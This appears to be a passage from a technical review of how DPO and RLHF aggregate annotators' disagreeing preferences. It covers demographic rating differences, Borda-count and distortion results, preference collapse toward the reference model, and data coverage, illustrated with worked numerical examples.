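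Men rated answers 20.9 per cent less stereotypically biased than women did. Conservatives rated them 27.9 per cent more sensitive than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 58 per cent more sensitive than White participants did. Ratings of helpfulness, a central aim of most preference training, differed only by age. People in their fifties found the answers 40.6 per cent less helpful than the youngest group did.

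The effects are probably smaller than these percentages suggest. The statistical model that Ali and colleagues used normally measures changes in the odds of a higher rating. If these percentages are changes in odds, a 44 per cent increase would raise a person's chance of giving a high rating from 50 to 59 per cent, and an 18 per cent decrease would lower it from 50 to 45 per cent.

A difference in ratings may also mean that one group is more generous. If a person rated every answer one point higher, the preference pairs made from their ratings would not change. The training experiment is stronger evidence that groups judge answers differently, because the models trained on their ratings behaved differently. Each group supplied the same amount of data, so the content of the ratings must explain the difference.

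But the experiment doesn't show that people are better off with a model trained on their own group's ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for emotional awareness, and its scores matched human experts' 85 per cent of the time. The low score of the model trained on Black participants' ratings could mean that it learned less from them, or that they recognise emotional awareness in answers to which GPT-4o-mini gave low scores. Distinguishing between these explanations would require Black participants to rate the trained models' answers.

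The effects of group were also modest compared with the effect of training at all. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, about seven times the difference between the men's and women's models. The alphas also suggest that group matters only modestly, because people in the same group, such as conservatives, disagreed widely about what is toxic.

### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

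When several people rate the same answer, a developer can keep all their ratings or reduce them to one. Ali and colleagues compared five methods and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity the most, by 0.242. Averaging the ratings reduced it by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, using one rater's score alone by 0.146, and using only the answers on which everyone agreed by 0.039. Keeping every rating therefore reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority voting did.

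Ali and colleagues conclude that voting suppresses minority perspectives and that dissent carries useful information about safety. The second claim has better support than the first. Averaging, like voting, reduces the ratings to a single number, but it worked almost as well as keeping them all, so much of the benefit may come from preserving how strongly people felt. Each answer had about three raters, so a dissenter is often one person, and the experiment doesn't show that the dissenters came from particular groups. Full consensus may have done poorly simply because it had far less to train on, since raters differed by at least one point on 85 per cent of the answers.

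The study is good evidence that groups' judgments can differ enough to change a trained model, but weak evidence of how much they differ in ordinary use, because people probably disagree more about hostile answers to questions about women than about help with a spreadsheet. The sample also covered only two rich countries and included just 98 people who called themselves simply conservative and 138 Black participants.

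### Evidence that groups agree

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google (2026) found much less variation between groups when they asked about personal advice. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, they wrote 2,262 short dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager who is as frightened of layoffs as the team must decide whether to admit it. Ten people from a pool of 550 judged each dilemma. Men chose the more empathetic action 43 per cent of the time and women 41 per cent. Americans and English people both chose it 42 per cent of the time. People under 35 chose it 47 per cent of the time and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41 per cent of the time, which was one of the larger gaps.

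The formula at the start of this section implies that gaps of this size would do little harm even in a very unbalanced log. But the gaps are averaged over many dilemmas, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. If women chose the empathetic action in one dilemma and men chose it in the next, both groups would score 50 per cent while disagreeing every time. A preference log records choices on individual prompts, so Taubenfeld and colleagues would need to compare the groups on each dilemma to show that the groups agree. Also, nearly all the raters were from the United States or England.

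Apparent differences between groups can also be noise. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people compared harmful answers with versions edited to be safer, and chose the safer one 67 per cent of the time. Native speakers of South Asian languages appeared to be 50 per cent less likely to do so than native English speakers, but no overall effect of language, location or experience was statistically significant.

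Forcing people to pick one answer may exaggerate how far apart they are. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. For 79 per cent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the country's several cultural and historical perspectives. Independence, for instance, can mean 1957 for Malaya or 1963 for Malaysia. But participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced a similar figure, about 80 per cent. The result mainly shows that people tolerate answers they wouldn't rank first. In the medicine example, members of M might accept the plain-language answer, and a forced choice would not record that.

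### Some labels may not reflect a preference

A more radical objection is that some annotators have no preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research from the 1960s in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. That research found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases, people form a view on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

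The researchers looked for pairs of very similar exchanges rated by the same PRISM participant. In 20 per cent of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among 44 such inconsistencies with identical prompts and replies, the researchers classed 57 per cent as non-attitudes and 32 per cent as preferences formed on the spot. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to all labels.

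They also analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of the same request at 0. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

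That doesn't show the new verdicts are better, and the researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The pattern may also have a statistical cause, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The filter could therefore favour severe raters over thoughtful ones.

Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the inconsistency. Non-attitudes are therefore a poor explanation for the group differences that Ali and colleagues found, because random answers would blur a difference between groups rather than create one. The result also suggests that a consistency filter would not remove one group much more than another, although a small effect could go unnoticed with only 100 annotators. Filters based on agreement, like OpenAI's test for labellers, and weighting schemes that discount dissenting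 labels are riskier, because they can exclude or discount the labels of a minority whose views are stable.

Groups can appear to have different preferences when they are only interpreting the instructions differently. For example, one group may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Consistency checks do not detect this problem, because each group can apply its own meaning consistently. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

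### When demographics are a good guide to preferences

Demographics are most useful when a characteristic affects how people experience the content. In Ali and colleagues' data, gender was linked to judgements of toxicity and stereotyping in answers about gender, but not to judgements of helpfulness. A developer who wants to know whether an answer insults women has good reason to include women among the raters.

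Differences between groups should be even larger when a characteristic, such as language or schooling, determines whether someone can use the answer at all. The studies described here can't measure this well, because PRISM excluded people who didn't speak English, and Ali and colleagues translated the material for their German participants. The studies found mostly small or moderate differences between groups, but they left out many of the people for whom the differences are likely to be largest. They could also collect reactions only to answers that existing models produced, which may not include the one a group would have liked best.

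Demographics are a much poorer guide to tastes in things like length and tone, which vary widely within a group. People's own requests can be more informative. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, rewarded length less in their ratings. To learn these tastes, a developer would do better to record such requests than to balance annotators by age or gender.

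### A sample, witnesses or representatives?

Even if we knew exactly how groups differ, we would still have to decide what a representative pool of annotators is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

Annotators may be there to apply the designers' judgement in cases the designers have no time to decide. InstructGPT's developers took this view when they wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". On this view, the designers can overrule an annotator who disagrees with them, and the annotator pool doesn't need to resemble the public.

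Annotators may instead provide evidence, and the right pool then depends on the question. If the question is what users like or find offensive, annotators are a sample, and each group's share of the log should match its share of the population. If the question is factual, such as whether a reader can safely follow the instructions for a medicine, annotators are closer to witnesses, and the pool needs people who are in a position to know. Ten members of N might be enough to show that the technical answer is dangerous, whether N makes up half of the users or 1 per cent, and outvoting them with M's labels would be a mistake.

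On the third model, annotators have authority as representatives of the public, like a small legislature. Coyne argues that this requires choosing people randomly or representatively, and a developer that agrees to be bound by their decisions. A small minority might also be given more than proportional influence. Filtering out annotators for disagreeing with the developer would defeat the purpose of having them represent the public.

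How we should read the evidence on disagreement depends on which of these roles annotators have. An alpha of 0.35 is worrying if they are meant to identify a fact, but unremarkable if they are a sample of people with different tastes. Someone who rates the same greeting at 10 and then at 100 is an unreliable witness, but if they are a representative, it is less clear that changing their mind is a reason to exclude their ratings.

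Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each kind of question. A company might decide its chatbot's tone itself, ask a representative sample what is offensive, consult people with relevant knowledge about a dose, and leave politically contested questions to a representative body. Standard DPO makes this difficult because a single label for the better answer combines all these judgements. Comparing a group's share of the log with its share of the population is the right test when annotators are a sample of users, but it is too weak when a few of them know about a danger that the rest can't see.

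## What does DPO do with a minority's preferences?

DPO fits one reward to everyone's labels. To see how this affects a minority, consider a single prompt with two answers, a log large enough that sampling error is negligible, and a model flexible enough to fit the log exactly.

### From group shares to the model's answers

Let $\Delta_g = r_g(A) - r_g(B)$ be the amount by which group $g$ prefers A to B, so that a member of the group picks A with probability $\sigma(\Delta_g)$. If all the groups label the same pair, A's share of the labels in the log is

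$$P = \sum_g p_g\,\sigma(\Delta_g)$$

DPO has a single number with which to explain this share, the reward difference implied by the model's own probabilities: $h = \beta\log\rho_\theta(A) - \beta\log\rho_\theta(B)$. The average loss is $-P\log\sigma(h) - (1-P)\log\sigma(-h)$, and its slope with respect to $h$ is $\sigma(h) - P$. The loss is therefore lowest when $\sigma(h) = P$, which gives

$$h = \log\frac{P}{1-P}, \qquad \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

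In the two-group example, where M supplies nine in ten labels, $P$ is 65.8 per cent and the fitted difference is 0.654. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability and β is 0.1, the trained model writes A rather than B with odds of about 690 to 1, or 99.9 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the log is fair, and 90 per cent of users really belong to M. The average reward difference across users is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so users are slightly better off with B on average. A policy that maximised average reward, with the same β and reference model, would write A about 27 per cent of the time. A DPO-trained policy would still write it 99.9 per cent of the time, because neither the log nor the loss has changed.

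Calculating the result for both sets of shares separates the sampling error from the loss of intensity:

| Shares of M and N | Labels for A | Difference DPO fits | A under DPO | Average reward difference | A under the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10, as in the log | 65.8% | +0.654 | 99.9% | −0.1 | 27% |
| 50–50, as among the users | 36.6% | −0.551 | 0.4% | −4.5 | almost 0% |

Correcting the shares, as importance weighting tries to do, is enough to make B win here. The gap between the two methods in the first row would remain even with correct shares, because DPO loses most of the information about how strongly N's members feel. Raising N's preference for B from 1 unit to 10 lowers A's share of the labels only from 68.5 to 65.8 per cent, because someone with a 1-unit preference already picks B most of the time. Raising it from 10 to 100 has almost no further effect.

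B has the higher average reward when N makes up more than 9.1 per cent of users. But even if each group's share of the log matches its share of users, B wins most of the labels only when N makes up more than 31.6 per cent. Between those two figures, DPO favours the answer with the lower average reward.

DPO takes some account of how strong preferences are. If M preferred A by only 0.1, its members would choose almost at random, so A would get 47 per cent of the labels and B would win even if N made up only 10 per cent of users. Information about strength is lost when preferences are strong, because the logistic curve flattens out. Shirali and colleagues express the same point as an approximation. DPO finds the best policy for the average user only if the average of the groups' choice probabilities is close to the choice probability of someone with the average reward. This holds when preferences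 are weak or similar, and fails when a few people feel strongly.

This analysis judges outcomes by average reward and assumes that units of reward are comparable across groups. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 10 units means only that people almost never choose the lower-reward answer. Someone can be that consistent about a trivial matter, such as a preferred spelling. In the medicine example, N's consistency does reflect a large stake, but we could not infer that from the labels alone.

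### Why DPO ranks answers by Borda count

When a prompt has only two answers, DPO can match any split of the labels with a single reward difference. With three or more, it usually has to compromise, because a mixture of groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model doesn't generally follow that model itself. The result of this compromise matches the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

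Let μ be the distribution of answers in the log's comparisons. The Borda count of an answer $y$ is the probability that a random labeller prefers it to a random opponent:

$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by this number. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each answer's reward is zero, which requires

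$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathrm{BC}(y)$$

The left side is the answer's predicted win rate, and the right side is its actual win rate. The left side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward.

The identity goes back to Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to language models trained on feedback from people who disagree. They assumed that every pair of answers appears equally often in the log. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO and to any choice of μ. In their version, the higher an answer's Borda count, the higher the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. An answer's probability can therefore grow by the largest factor and still be low if the reference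 model rarely wrote that answer.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which spares the majority a minor annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need to pay for college.

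Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the Borda count and average reward give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average reward are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution isn't too unusual. Ordinary differences in taste may come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other content. They don't treat average reward as a safe default either, since a rule that responds fully to strong preferences could let the most extreme users decide.

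They tested the theory on Anthropic's public preference data, in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Labels made for different purposes combine in the same way as labels from different groups. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, a reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 3.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1 per cent for one trained on both. The combined model has no information about which purpose each label served, so it learns a compromise that neither set of labellers intended.

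The Borda count can favour an answer that nobody likes much, because an answer can score highly by doing reasonably well against every alternative. Shirali and colleagues imagine three groups of readers of equal size. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. They win only 50.3 per cent of their comparisons with either of the others. Here DPO mainly treats strong, opposed preferences almost as if they were indifference. With β at 0.1 and a uniform reference, it would make a medium summary about 14 per cent more likely than a long one, while the policy that maximises average reward would make a long one 28 times as likely as a medium one.

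The proof lets every answer have its own reward. A real model scores all answers with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that, for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, the fitted reward can rank one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. Such cases may be rare, but they show that the Borda count is an idealisation and that a trained model can do worse.

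### An unpopular answer can decide the winner

Average reward depends only on the users. The Borda count also depends on μ, and so on which answers the logging policy happened to write. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups give three answers these rewards:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
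| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average, but answer 1 wins 49.8 per cent of direct comparisons between the two. Answer 1 beats answer 3 more often than answer 2 does, 57.5 per cent of the time compared with 52.0 per cent. The more often answer 3 appears in the log, the more this advantage counts.

If answers 1 and 2 appear equally often in the log, DPO ranks answer 2 first when answer 3 makes up 2 per cent of the log's answers, and answer 1 first when it makes up 4 per cent. The top answer changes at about 3.7 per cent. More data doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited labels and the log includes every possible comparison.

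Such a small change in the log has a small effect on the model. At β = 0.1, with a uniform reference, answer 2 goes from 4 per cent more likely than answer 1 to under 1 per cent less likely. The effect is larger if the log contains all three answers equally often. DPO then makes answer 1 about twice as likely as answer 2, whereas the policy that maximises average reward would make answer 2 about 150 times as likely as answer 1.

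A log can easily become imbalanced in this way, because language models tend to write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that adding near-copies of one answer can change the rewards that a Bradley-Terry fit gives to the others. If the logging policy paraphrases answer 3 more often, the extra copies may change which of the other two answers wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

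Shirali and colleagues tested how often this could happen with real opinions, using 1,519 multiple-choice questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents from the options each group chose, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20 per cent), and the top option could change for 136. For half of the 306, moving less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. These percentages may not carry over to preference logs, because the data are survey options rather than chatbot answers and the rewards rest on an assumed model of choice. Still, the results show that the problem can arise with real opinions, though most rankings were stable.

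### What anonymous labels leave out

A better loss function might seem able to recover the lost intensity. With one anonymous label per person, no loss function can do this in general, because populations with different average preferences can produce identical logs. Three populations that would all give A 65.8 per cent of the labels show why:

| Population | Average reward difference (A minus B) |
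|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.654 | +0.654 |
| 90% prefer A by 1, 10% prefer B by 10 | −0.1 |
| 90% prefer A by 1, 10% prefer B by 100 | −9.1 |

The three populations' label shares differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, and a tiny adjustment to the rewards would make them equal. Yet A is the better answer for the first population, while B is much better for the third. Any method that uses only the labels must treat all three populations alike, so it will be wrong about at least one.

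Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result for people who always pick the answer they prefer. Shirali and colleagues proved it for any continuous model of choice, provided there are at least two kinds of user and two answers. Halpern and colleagues attribute the result to the curve that links reward differences to choices. Because the curve bends, the same average choice can come from different mixtures of strong and weak preferences. If it were a straight line, average choices would reveal average rewards.

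Developers can get around the impossibility with stronger assumptions or additional data. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents a method that recovers the ranking by average utility under added assumptions about how preferences vary. Halpern and colleagues mention recording how long people take to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel. Collecting several labels from the same person also helps, but developers must then record which labels came from the same person.

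Majority voting, which Halpern and colleagues describe as common, discards even more information. If three people drawn at random from the log's population judged each pair in the two-group example, a majority would choose A 73 per cent of the time, and the fitted difference would rise from 0.654 to 0.99.

### How much can the average user lose?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured the damage this missing information can do, using a concept from voting theory called distortion. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, users get a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

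The ratio is meaningful only if utilities share a scale, so Gölz and colleagues assume that every person's utility for every answer lies between 0 and 1. A person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(y) - u(y')))$, where κ measures how sharply choices follow utilities and is the same for everyone. They consider one prompt at a time, with a finite list of answers and a number of comparisons that grows without limit. They also assume that the labellers are a fair sample of the users, so distortion measures only the loss of intensity.

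If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

once the number of possible answers is large. This is close to 1 when κ is small and close to κ/2 when it is large. The formula compares two slopes of the logistic curve: its slope at zero, where weak preferences lie, and its average slope between utility differences of 0 and 1. The more the curve flattens, the less a strong preference counts relative to a weak one. Oddly, then, people who always pick the answer they like better leave a less informative log than people who sometimes waver, because wavering reveals that a preference is weak.

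The proof uses a population in which a small minority has utility 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has utility 0 for the special answer and a tiny utility for every other answer. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. The special answer has by far the highest average utility, but no one can identify it from the log.

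Nash learning from human feedback gives the best possible guarantee. It treats the choice of a policy as a game between two players, rather than fitting a reward. Each player submits a policy and wins if people prefer that policy's answers. The trained model is an equilibrium of this game, so no permitted policy would beat it more than half the time. The table compares Nash learning's guarantee with DPO's, which in this setting is the same as that of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

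| Method | Free to move any distance from the reference model | Required to stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D(\kappa)$, the best possible | $D(\kappa)$, the best possible |
| DPO | At least about κ when κ is large; at most $D(\kappa)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with κ |

*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) lowered the upper limit for the Borda rule from $D(\kappa)^2$ to $2D(\kappa)$ for logs that compare all answers equally often. At κ = 10, the limit falls from 25 to 10, and the best possible value is 5. DPO's guarantee is therefore at most about twice as bad as the best one when there is no restriction on how far the model may move.

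The two-group example fits this framework with κ = 10 if members of N have utility 1 for B, members of M have utility 0.1 for A, and all other utilities are 0. If 90 per cent of users are in M, always writing A gives an average utility of 0.09, while B would give 0.10, so users lose little on average. If N makes up 31 per cent of users, A still gets more labels, but B would give about 4.5 times as much utility. Nash learning would not help in either case, because with only two answers and no penalty for moving away from a reference model, it always picks the one with more labels.

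The exponential result in the table comes from a mismatch between the log and the reference model. Suppose that most people love answer *c* and slightly like *a*, while a very small minority cares only about *b*. Almost all the comparisons in the log involve *c*, which usually wins. Because of the minority, *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, so *b* gets a higher fitted reward than *a*. This ranking would not matter if the model could write *c*, but the reference model almost never does, and training must keep the model close to the reference. So the model is left with *a* and *b*, and it writes *b*, which is useless to nearly everyone.

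Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that the exponential loss isn't inherent in the method. They analyse a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that limits extreme rewards. When the answers in the log come from the reference model, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to κ, the same rate as the best possible guarantee. Otherwise, in a representative case, it grows roughly as $\kappa B$, where $B$ limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the log and its probability under the reference model. If these never differ by more than a factor of 100, $B$ is about 4.6. Developers who train on answers written by other models, as Olmo 3's did, have more reason to worry about this extra factor than those who use the reference model's own answers.

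Distortion concerns the average user, and a method can do well on average while failing a particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's guarantee doesn't extend to subgroups. They simulated comparisons from people's real ratings of four coffees, then used held-out ratings to measure each group's satisfaction. On average across their runs, the worst-served group would have got 28 per cent more utility from the best fixed mix of coffees for that group than it got from Nash learning.

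### When the reference model already favours the majority

So far, the reference model in the two-group example has given A and B the same probability, which real reference models rarely do. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the pull towards the reference model can suppress minority preferences even when the reward model represents people's choices perfectly. They call the extreme case preference collapse.

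Taking logarithms of the formula for DPO's solution shows how this works:

$$\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The trained model's leaning is the reference model's leaning plus the labellers' leaning multiplied by 1/β. It writes A as often as people choose it, which is 65.8 per cent of the time in the example, only if β is 1 and the reference model is neutral. If the reference model writes A 90 per cent of the time, training at β = 1 raises this to 95 per cent, although only 65.8 per cent of the labels favour A.

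At β = 0.1, the magnified labels usually matter more than the reference model, and a narrow majority becomes near-certainty even if the reference model doesn't favour its answer. But a sufficiently one-sided reference model can still override the labels. Suppose a developer corrects the shares in the example to 50–50, so that 63 per cent of the labels favour B. If the reference model wrote A 99.9 per cent of the time, the trained model would still write it 80 per cent of the time. Lowering β further would reduce the reference model's influence, but it would also magnify every majority in the log. A reference model that favours a minority's answer can protect that minority in the same way.

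Xiao and colleagues checked whether reference models are one-sided by sampling pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks rapidly as the text gets longer.

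If so, the experiment shows less about minorities than the term "preference collapse" suggests. Two texts can express the same view but have very different probabilities because one is longer. A reader in N cares about the total probability of all the plain-language answers the model could write, and comparing single texts doesn't measure that.

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty for departing from the reference model with a term that rewards variety, so that the model writes each answer as often as the reward model predicts people would choose it. To keep the text fluent, they retain the old penalty for answers to which the reference model gives very low probability. At β = 1, this reduced their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT. Llama's text became somewhat less predictable, and its answers more than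 doubled in length.

If the model in the two-group example matched the labels exactly, it would write B 34 per cent of the time. Most of that share comes from members of M, who pick B in about a quarter of their comparisons. This mix of answers may be a reasonable compromise on a question of taste, but on the question about the medicine, the model would still give readers in N an answer they cannot safely act on about two times in three.

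## What happens when the answers a group wants are missing from the data?

So far in the two-group example, every labeller could pick the plain-language answer. If the logging policy instead produced almost only technical answers, then even if members of N supplied half of the labels, matching their share of the users, their labels would mostly record which technical answer they found less confusing.

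A shortage of people and a shortage of answers multiply each other. If the logging policy writes a plain answer with probability $b$, and draws the two answers in each pair independently, a log of $n$ pairs will contain about

$$n\,p_N \cdot 2b(1-b)$$

comparisons in which a member of N sees one plain and one technical answer. With 10,000 pairs, N supplying 10 per cent of the labels and 1 per cent of answers in plain language, that is about 20 comparisons. Raising N's share of the labels to 50 per cent gives about 100. Leaving N's share at 10 per cent but making half of the answers plain gives 500. If $b$ is zero, recruiting more members of N doesn't help at all.

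### Measuring coverage

The usual measure of coverage compares how often a policy writes an answer with how often that answer appears in the log. A log whose answers follow the distribution μ covers a policy π with constant $C$ if

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le C$$

If 1 per cent of the logged answers are the plain one, a policy that always writes it has a ratio of 100. If none are, the ratio is infinite and the log doesn't cover the policy.

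*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes versions of this condition by which policies it must hold for. Global coverage requires the same $C$ to work for every possible policy, including one that always writes the rarest answer. Local coverage requires this only for policies within a given divergence of the reference model. The weakest version applies only to the best policy.

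DPO provably needs global coverage, assuming that the reference model generated the logged answers. With global coverage, the trained model's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the average squared error of the fitted reward on the logged answers. Reinforcement learning with a bounded reward model needs only local coverage. Global coverage is hard to achieve in a language model's log because a prompt has an enormous number of possible answers.

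### An answer that the log never compared

A case with three answers shows what goes wrong. The log compares only A and B, two-thirds of the labels favour A, and β is 1. Both of these policies fit the log perfectly:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| First policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Second policy | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The DPO loss depends only on how much the ratio of A's probability to B's has changed, and both policies make A twice as likely as B. The loss is therefore the same whether the model writes C a tenth of the time or most of the time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the solution for outputs outside the data can be arbitrary.

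The toy case from Zeng and colleagues gave a similar result, but its log held a single, one-sided comparison. Song and colleagues show that the problem remains when people sometimes pick the worse answer and DPO estimates the rewards almost correctly. In their construction, the reference model never writes C, and the trained model slightly understates the rewards of both A and B. At β = 0.1, understating each by 0.1 moves 63 per cent of the probability to C. Real language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so this is an extreme case.

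Experiments have found milder shifts of probability to answers outside the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight answers. In one instance, DPO raised the probability of an answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two logged answers gradually fell during training. The lost probability must have gone to other texts, but this measurement doesn't show whether they were nonsense or good answers that nobody had logged.

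Moving probability to answers outside the log can help a neglected group, because a real model doesn't learn about each answer separately. Song and colleagues give an example with three answers, in which the second lies halfway between the other two in the features the model uses. Suppose these are a technical answer, a slightly simplified one and a plain one, and the log compares only the first two, with 75 per cent of labels favouring the simplified answer. If β is 1 and the reference model writes each answer a third of the time, DPO raises the plain answer to 69 per cent and lowers the simplified one to 23 per cent, even though most labels favoured the simplified one. This result would be right for readers in N. But if the three answers were summaries of increasing length and readers wanted the middle one, the same calculation would give them summaries that are too long.

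Song and colleagues limit such drift with HyPO, a version of DPO that also samples new answers from the model during training and uses them to apply the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model. These answers need no labels. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44 to 51 per cent, and the divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. HyPO makes strange answers less likely, but that does little for a group whose preferred answer the reference model rarely writes.

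### Do models write the answers people want?

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often real candidate answers leave out what people want. In their example, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but the model may offer only secular replies.

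Researchers surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and picked one of four short answers for each. One was a Llama model's default answer. The researchers had chosen the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a value dimension.

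The analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. A participant's score on each dimension is the average of their choices, with 0 for a traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for a balanced answer and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer. People differed widely within each country, but the five countries looked similar to one another.

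Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one. In English, nearly all the scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side, and the scores matched 41 per cent of human preference scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

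The 41 per cent is the share of people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions, not an approval rate. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, because that answer usually duplicated one end of a dimension and would have skewed the scores. Participants picked it 61 per cent of the time in the United States and 35 per cent in India, so many people outside the 41 per cent may have been content with the default much of the time. The models are also old by now, and the newest Claude among them was 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

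The coverage figures are more relevant to preference logs, because developers usually create candidates by running the same model several times and letting chance vary the wording. With four candidates per prompt, Zhang and colleagues found at least one traditional answer in 15 per cent of sets and at least one survival answer in 30 per cent, averaged across models. Making word choice more random did not reliably make the values in the answers more diverse.

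They then asked a model to write all four answers together and to make them "represent diverse values", without naming any. Coverage rose to 60 per cent for traditional values and 53 per cent for survival values, so the models could evidently already write such answers. A model that writes the four together can make each answer different from the earlier ones, which it can't do in separate runs.

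### Training on ordinary and diverse candidates

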